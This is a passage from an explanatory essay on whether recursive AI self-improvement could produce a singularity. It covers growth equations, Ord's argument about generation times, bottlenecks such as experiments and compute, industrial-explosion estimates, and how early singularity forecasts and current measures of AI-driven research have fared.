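| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | two minutes short of 48 | 61.5 |

At the end of the fourth year, when computer speed in the original model becomes infinite, the computers in the revised model are only 64 times faster than at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase each year. After six years they are about a billion times faster than at the start. At the old pace of two years per doubling, they would be eight times faster.

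A model that never reaches infinity can still make absurd predictions. If the minimum doubling time were a day instead of a month, speeds would eventually rise each year by a factor of 2³⁶⁵, a number with 110 digits, and no physical computer could sustain that growth for long.

### The standard growth equation

Most recent models describe the feedback with a single equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of the AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, the rate of progress is multiplied by 2ʳ. If r is 1, the rate doubles along with A, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, that percentage falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A follows a hyperbola or a similar curve that reaches infinity at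 a finite date.

Small differences in r have large effects. In the table below, A starts at 1, and its initial growth rate would double it every two years if that rate stayed constant.

| r | Type of growth | A after 20 years | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 8 | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 20 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1,024 | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 135,000 | 29 years |
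| 2 | hyperbolic | none | 2.9 years |

Solomonoff's researchers correspond to r = 2, because their percentage growth rate is proportional to their speed. In the table they reach infinity after 2.9 years instead of four, because the equation assumes that every small improvement speeds them up immediately, whereas in the original series they speed up only after each doubling is complete.

Economists have a theory of where r comes from. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, which Ord writes as

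dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for some researchers duplicating work or spending their time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed group of researchers adds the same absolute amount to A each year, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

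With a fixed number of human researchers, r is simply 1 − β, which is less than 1, and progress can't even stay exponential. But suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Then twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power available. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

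So r = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. This means progress runs away if extra researchers speed it up more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical illustration, taking λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01 from earlier work on AI research, which makes r equal to 1.39. If software efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it every four and a half months, the equation reaches infinity in less than 17 months. Li and colleagues say this is not a forecast. The estimate of λ is surprising, since Ord takes λ to be at most 1, meaning that twice the researchers get at most twice as much done. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion.

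The derivation holds computing power constant and assumes that researchers need nothing else, such as extra chips for experiments. It also assumes that the number of AI researchers grows while their individual ability stays the same. Ord calls this a labour explosion and thinks it gives something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. However, he points out that this is not the process Good described.

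### Von Foerster's population curve

Equations of this kind have also been used outside AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Li and colleagues recount that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and noted a month before that date that the world's population was still finite.

About three billion people were alive in 1960, about 67 years before the curve's final date. A simple hyperbola through that point predicts eight billion people around 2002 and 200 billion one year before the final date. The world's population actually reached eight billion in 2022.

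The economist Michael Kremer later put the sensible mechanism behind the curve into equations. More people have more ideas, and better technology lets the Earth support more people. This feedback loop weakened because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. A fit to twenty centuries of data could not have revealed this, since hardly anyone was rich for most of that time.

The failure doesn't show that a loop in AI research would weaken too, because a more efficient program provides more labour on the same chips without anyone having to decide to have children. But it does show that when such a model predicts an infinity, some part of the loop must change before that date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. The equations could still be useful if they described several thousandfold increases correctly before breaking down.

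### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation. Consider instead

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit as A grows, but very slowly. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times.

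The lengths of the doublings explain the difference. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so together they take a finite time. With A log A, the doublings shrink roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕, and the sum of that series grows past any number you care to name. More generally, if progress at level A happens at a rate f(A), each small gain takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ gives the date of infinity:

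t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity only if this total is finite. (The rate of progress must also stay above zero all the way up, or A gets stuck.)

Kurzweil arrived at A log A before Ord did. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred it to equations that reach infinity, because he found it hard to see how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He thought the resulting double exponential growth was already visible in long-run data. He and Ord justified the formula in the same way: A is the number of researchers, and each researcher's contribution grows with log A because they learn a little from one another.

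But getting exactly this result would take a coincidence. Squaring the logarithm would bring the infinity back, and even mild crowding among researchers could slow the growth to exponential or less. Ord says he would treat the whole category as an interesting footnote if each round of improvement didn't take time.

### Why the length of a round matters

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability instantly helped to produce the next. But real AI systems improve in steps, because engineers have to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

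Suppose each generation takes one year and increases A by its own square. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite after every generation, and there are only finitely many generations before any given date. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the version with steps has only reached 2. As long as the generation time never falls below some minimum, no formula for the gains can make A infinite in a finite time.

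So a singularity requires shrinking generation times. Ord proves that when capability grows in steps like these, it reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of the following are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays bounded however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

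Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, because its generation times add up to four years and the speed doubles with each generation. If every generation must take at least one month, the generation times no longer have a finite sum, and the first condition fails.

In notes from 1999 and 2003, Moravec found that progress could run away even if machines didn't speed up exponentially. If the nth generation of machines is n² times faster than the first, and the first generation takes two years, an infinite number of generations takes about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times faster, the total time has no limit. The boundary between the two cases is a speedup of roughly n × log n × log log n, continued with further logarithms. Progress can still be fast below that boundary. With a speedup of n, the first thousand generations would take just 15 years.

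Ord illustrates how sharp his theorem is with two imaginary loops. In the first, the generation times shrink as 1/n and each turn multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the generation times have no finite sum. In the second, which does produce a singularity, the generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth turn adds only 1/n to A.

With a first turn of one year, however, the loop without a singularity would seem much more alarming. Starting from A = 1, it would reach a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The loop with a singularity would take about 100 years to reach infinity, and its first million turns would take 13 years and raise A by only 14. The theorem can be used to determine whether a model reaches infinity, but not whether people living through the process should worry. Ord agrees that progress without a singularity could be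 dangerous. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would still bring a decade's worth of advances.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In one of their models, progress depends on the capability that existed some fixed time earlier, as it would if laboratories took that long to put new systems to work. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents capability from reaching infinity, though it can still grow as a double exponential.

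Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could shrink toward zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. But these rewrites would soon stop yielding improvements unless somebody also improved the model. Faster AI could cut all these times substantially, but Ord expects each to reach a minimum eventually.

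### Phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum and capability has a ceiling, progress would go through several stages. Ord sketches these stages for the case where each turn of the loop improves capability by a constant percentage.

He starts from the period when people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, so the growth rate keeps rising and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, improvements become harder to find, growth slows and capability levels off.

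Suppose each turn of the loop raises capability by 20%. The first turn takes a year, and each later turn is 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Turns reach that minimum after a little over nine years and 24 turns, when capability is about 80 times its starting level. By then growth has risen from 20% a year to nearly ninefold a year, and it stays at that rate until the ceiling takes effect. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite after exactly ten years. A hyperbola would fit the first eight years of this growth very well, but it would wrongly predict a date at which capability becomes infinite.

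The final level is at least as uncertain as the speed. It is tempting to assume that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower ceilings where it might stop first:

- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program.
- The available data may lack the information needed to learn some skills, particularly ones that people can't put into words.
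- The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that stop it earlier still.

Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels.

### What could anyone measure?

Suppose a laboratory's systems improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would multiply more than a thousandfold in the first year. The laboratory might mistake this for hyperbolic growth, but the curve has no singularity. Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a few months can provide evidence but can't confirm or rule out a singularity. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

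Chance adds another difficulty. Li and colleagues replace the smooth equation with one in which improvements arrive at random, at a rate that depends on current capability. The threshold for an explosion stays the same, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of one. Even for an observer who knew all the model's parameters, the uncertainty would shrink only in proportion to the expected time remaining. If it were two years when the explosion was expected in four years, it would be two weeks when the explosion was expected in four weeks.

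People also have to decide what A is. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Ord observes that taking a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into something slower but can't remove a singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound.

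Other changes of scale can remove a singularity, as with Hutter's two scales for chess. When a system stops making mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%. Ord thinks a well-known measure of AI progress has a similar defect. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. That length could in principle become infinite even if the system had only become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea.

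### Automating research across the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's theory to the rest of the economy, modelling several sectors that affect one another. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one field of research help other fields, so better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computers and more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

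Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition more simply in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers. Every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. To check whether this holds, an economist needs to know what share of income goes to workers, how quickly research gets harder in each technology sector, and what share of tasks AI can do.

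If AI took over just 13% of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would only double. Automating research on computer hardware has several times as much effect as automating the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent AI trends. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. An economy only just over the threshold might need many decades to reach one, for the same reason that r = 1.1 took ten times as long as r = 2 in the table above.

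The 13% figure depends heavily on an assumption about how tasks combine. The model uses a standard formula, called Cobb–Douglas, in which enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If automated tasks had a weight of 13% and machines did a million times more of them, output would rise about sixfold and keep rising as the machines improved. If every product instead required its tasks in fixed proportions, and machines took over tasks that had filled 13% of people's working time, people could produce only about 15% more by moving to the remaining tasks, even if the machines were infinitely fast. Real economies presumably fall between these extremes. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth could still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

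Ord's point about generation times also applies to the six-year singularity. If designing a chip or training an AI model takes some minimum time, the economy would fall behind the growth model's predictions before the final date, though output might have grown many times over by then.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, has roughly estimated the odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern acceleration, not a singularity. The software loop is the least likely of the three to keep accelerating by itself, but it is also the fastest. Ord's generation times suggest that one turn of it can take months or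 less, while a turn of either chip loop can take years because it requires factories and new manufacturing equipment.

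## What would hold back a civilisation that thinks faster than it can act?

A fast mind still has to wait for cells to divide, concrete to set and deliveries to arrive. Sceptics of the singularity have long argued that such waits set the pace of progress, so faster thinking would change less than people expect. Others point to limited computing power, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, or economic history. Most of these sceptics accept that fast minds would speed up progress, and the argument is mainly about how much.

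### Kelly's "thinkism"

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a well-known argument that waiting times would limit even a superhuman AI. His blog post *Thinkism* described a scenario popular among believers in the singularity, in which such an AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced ones. Kelly himself predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

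Kevin Kelly thought the singularity scenario confused intelligence with work, and he called the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which still grow at their normal speed.

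Part of the scenario has since come true, at least for natural proteins. The program AlphaFold predicts how they fold, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. *Machines of Loving Grace* counts this as a success for machine intelligence, since AlphaFold did far better than decades of careful physics modelling. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, which is roughly what Kelly would have expected.

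### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a formula that fits Kelly's argument well. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project, and a machine does the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind a million times faster does the thinking in about five minutes, so the project takes a year and five minutes. That is almost ten times faster, and ten is the limit however fast the mind thinks. If thinking were only half of the project, the limit would be two.

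Most of the gain also comes from the first increases in speed. Thinking ten times faster makes the ten-year project 5.3 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster. After the millionfold speedup, thinking even faster could save at most five minutes, while running the experiments in six months would double the project's speed.

### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a broader account in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thought intelligence would work the same way. Once there is plenty of it, other things run short:

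- Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow the use of new inventions, and an AI that respected people would accept some of that delay.
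- Physics sets some absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Chaos is the least familiar of these limits. If the errors in a forecast grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only six days.

Amodei expected fast minds to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He guessed that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. His main evidence was that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, and often could have made them earlier. CRISPR, for instance, comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years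 to realise it could be used to edit genes.

He was even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though both scenarios require at least a century of progress a year on average, because researchers need time to build instruments and learn from failed attempts. A delay of several months matters much more in a one-year programme than in a ten-year one.

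Amodei presents these estimates as guesses, and he has an interest in large ones because his company sells AI. He and Kelly disagree less than they appear to, since both reject an overnight transformation and Kelly accepted that superhuman AI would probably speed up discovery. A reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong made the opposite complaint, asking how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks can't be avoided.

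### How to wait less for experiments

Amdahl's formula treats the experiments as fixed, but a better thinker might need fewer of them. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that superhuman minds could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale and many at once, and choose them better. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

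Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, and each test takes a week. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need nearly ten years on average. If she can test mixtures, she can put half the compounds in one flask, see whether it works and discard the wrong half. Repeating this will find the compound in ten weeks. With enough equipment to test every compound separately at once, she needs only one week, and only a faster test could shorten that.

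Shrinking an experiment sometimes makes it faster. *Think Twice* proposes replacing the weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A grain that falls one millimetre lands more than 200 times sooner than a weight dropped from the top of the tower. A trial of an anti-ageing drug is harder to shorten, because it may take decades to see whether people live longer. Amodei suggested that researchers most need reliable early signs of ageing, which would let them judge a drug without waiting for patients to grow old.

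*Think Twice* also offers historical evidence that progress has often waited for thought. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator, the Antikythera mechanism, around 100 BC, and nobody built anything of similar complexity for 1,400 years. These cases are good evidence that experiments don't always set the pace of progress. They don't show how often thought was the bottleneck, though, because hindsight draws attention to inventions that people could have made earlier and not to those that had to wait for new data.

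The essay's other example is the Second World War, which it credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. Its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. That figure is generous, because engineers were already developing radar and jet engines in the 1930s. Governments also spent enormous sums on laboratories and factories, so we can't tell from the war what extra thought alone could have achieved.

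### Can thought replace computing power?

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow. But the experiments need a great deal of computing power, and an AI doesn't get more chips by improving its own software. If computing power is the main constraint, millions of extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm can't make up for missing cars by hiring more drivers, so σ is close to zero. A farmer can clear weeds with either workers or weedkiller, so σ is high. More exactly, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher.

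The next table shows why this number matters. It assumes that computing power stays fixed and that thought begins with 90% of the weight in research.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thought | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 810,000 |

The row for σ = 0.5 follows Amdahl's law again. Whenever σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much thought goes in. An explosion in software alone would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if that were true, human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, and they find it fairly implausible.

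Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing use at the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If these companies bought much more computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages, that would suggest computing and staff can replace each other.

On this simple model, σ was 2.58, which means thought can replace computing power quite easily. But AI models also became much larger over those years, and researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the best models. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second model, based on how many such experiments a company can afford. Computing became cheaper, but experiments of this size grew so fast that their cost rose faster than wages. The companies still shifted their spending from staff to computing, which suggests that extra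 staff couldn't replace experiments. The second model puts σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, any number of extra researchers would achieve nothing without more computing power.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

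In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI progress could keep accelerating despite costly experiments and months-long training runs. They note that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so each round of improvement could make the next one quicker.

This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but it fails in Whitfill and Wu's second model. There, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but laboratories also use them to build more powerful models, which need larger experiments. If researchers could learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand times as many, but they would get that gain only once. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict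 how large ones will behave.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Diminishing returns are one of the philosopher David Thorstad's main arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of chips on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. He concluded that defenders of sustained acceleration are making an extraordinary claim without enough evidence.

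The 18-fold increase in the number of chip researchers is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. If the researchers were programs, and every doubling of density let twice as many of them run, their number would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work, so progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

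It is less clear whether software progress could sustain its own feedback loop. With the same number of chips, doubling the research effort on AI algorithms would have to at least double their quality. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, past research suggests a good chance that it does, but the estimates also allow for the possibility that it doesn't. Whitfill and Wu call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

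In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates come from a model with many uncertain inputs, several of which they had to guess.

These odds address only part of Thorstad's case. He was arguing against growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far beyond people. Even three years of progress in one year wouldn't show that growth would continue this way, because the burst could fade as further improvements became harder.

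### Hanson's argument from history

In 1998, Hanson based his objections to Vinge on the record of economic growth, which rose for millennia without faster brains and then responded little to faster processors. Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter. In posts exchanged with colleagues, he also suggested judging when that would change by comparing the total power of the world's computers with that of its brains.

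Suppose computers begin with a thousandth of humanity's brainpower and double every two years, while humanity's stays the same. After ten years, the combined total has grown by only 3%, and an economist would see hardly any effect. After 20 years, computers match people, and after 30 they provide almost all the thinking, so the total then doubles roughly every two years. Hanson's objection could therefore be right about the past but little help in predicting the future. But this assumes, as Finney did, that computers solve problems about as effectively as brains of equal power.

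Hanson replied that even if this were so, a doubling every two years might not be enough for the very rapid growth that Vinge described. He also doubted that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of people working on it. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers were not improving three times as fast. He did not expect them to improve twice as fast the next year if companies hired twice as many people to develop them. Adding more AI researchers might likewise speed up progress less than their numbers suggest.

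Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could use them. He called the result "social shear", with some people racing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that the economy had long worked this way, since people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice. If he is right, extra ideas would help less than extra factories and more people willing to use the ideas.

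### How quickly could industry double?

Fast minds might respond by automating the physical work too. Robots could then build factories that produce more robots, a process some researchers call an industrial explosion. The key measure is the doubling time, the time such an economy takes to produce a second copy of itself.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers. They estimate that more productive workers could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and a shift of people into manual work could double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10, and they think this could happen within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Finally, nanotechnology,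 which builds things from atoms and molecules, might let physical labour double in days. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, without assuming any new breakthroughs after AI can do people's cognitive work. Binder used the US government's tables of what every industry buys from every other, and found that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. According to Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the result holds even under heavy regulation.

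For output to double in a year, the average factory, mine or power station has to help produce another like itself within that time. The estimate also depends on construction times, which tables of purchases don't record. For minds running 1,000 times faster than ours, each one-year doubling would take a thousand subjective years.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers an even faster possibility, in which the economy doubles every week, and the natural resources that would limit it. Living things can copy themselves that quickly; some bacteria do it in 20 minutes. But an economy that doubled every week would be about a thousand times larger after ten weeks and 4.5 quadrillion times larger after a year, so it would run out of materials or energy on Earth long before the year was over. Yearly doubling could last longer, since it would take ten years to grow the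 economy a thousandfold.

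## How have the forecasts fared so far?

Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's and Kurzweil's main dates are still to come. AI systems now do much of the work of developing new ones. The most careful calculation so far suggests that they don't yet speed up that work enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that calculation depends on some very rough numbers.

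### Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He based this forecast on the speed of electronic parts and his belief that very large artificial neural networks would be practical. He was right that such networks would be practical, but training today's networks takes far more computing power than any twentieth-century machine had.

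Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named exact years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising it within the next thirty. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. No such intelligence arrived before 2005, as he expected, and the rest of the forecast can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030.

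His essay also opened with a tighter claim, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. By then the fastest supercomputer performed more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, well above the usual estimates for the human brain. If "means" covers only hardware, he was right, but nobody knew how to turn that hardware into a superhuman mind.

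If no singularity was coming, Vinge expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, because faster chips ran too hot. But manufacturers kept adding processors to each chip, and neural networks can use the extra processors because they do many calculations at once.

Moravec's forecasts were more accurate for computers than for robots. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated how much computing it takes to match the retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers reached it by 2002, and graphics cards for home computers had passed it by 2019. But his estimate for the brain is 100 to 1,000 times lower than the ones Hutter cites, so he may have set the target too low.

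In 1999 Moravec forecast that general-purpose robots would have the mental power of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. In 2010 most home robots were vacuum cleaners. Moravec had observed that it is easier to make a computer do well on intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's perception and movement.

Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for more than twenty years, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His dates depend mainly on how fast the price of computing falls, and it has fallen more slowly than he predicted. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by 2019. He estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a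 second, but a graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2019 performed roughly 10¹⁴, even at low precision.

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity looks worse. He chose it as the year in which people would create a billion times as much machine intelligence as all the human intelligence of 2005, assuming that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. A current AI chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $1,000 buys only about 10¹⁴. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would take 40 doublings in 19 years, or about one every six months, whereas doubling every two years would give only nine or ten.

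AI has nevertheless improved much faster than the price of computing has fallen. One reason is that developers spent more, so the computing power used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold each year from 2010. Another is that training methods improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Kurzweil may still win his bet, but if he does, cheaper hardware won't be the main reason.

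### How much of AI research does AI do?

Good's feedback loop depends on machines that help to design better machines, and AI companies now use their models for this every day. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use, comparable to using a spreadsheet instead of paper.

The companies' own figures have risen steeply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that its systems complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

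Even if 26% is accurate, the effect on the speed of research could be modest. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 26% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the speed. The index also does not show which tasks AI completes, and the remaining ones may be the hardest.

Other figures measure activity. Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, but they warn that such numbers don't measure how much useful research the agents do.

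In surveys, staff at Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers polled by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of this, though. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR repeats the warning about surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic. The review adds that AI could greatly speed up research before it automates all of it.

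Outsiders can't easily use public tests to work out how much faster AI development has become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had nearly solved the test. But as the company points out, test scores don't measure the speedup in AI development. Most of the evidence for it therefore comes from companies that sell AI.

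### What happened when agents tried open-ended research

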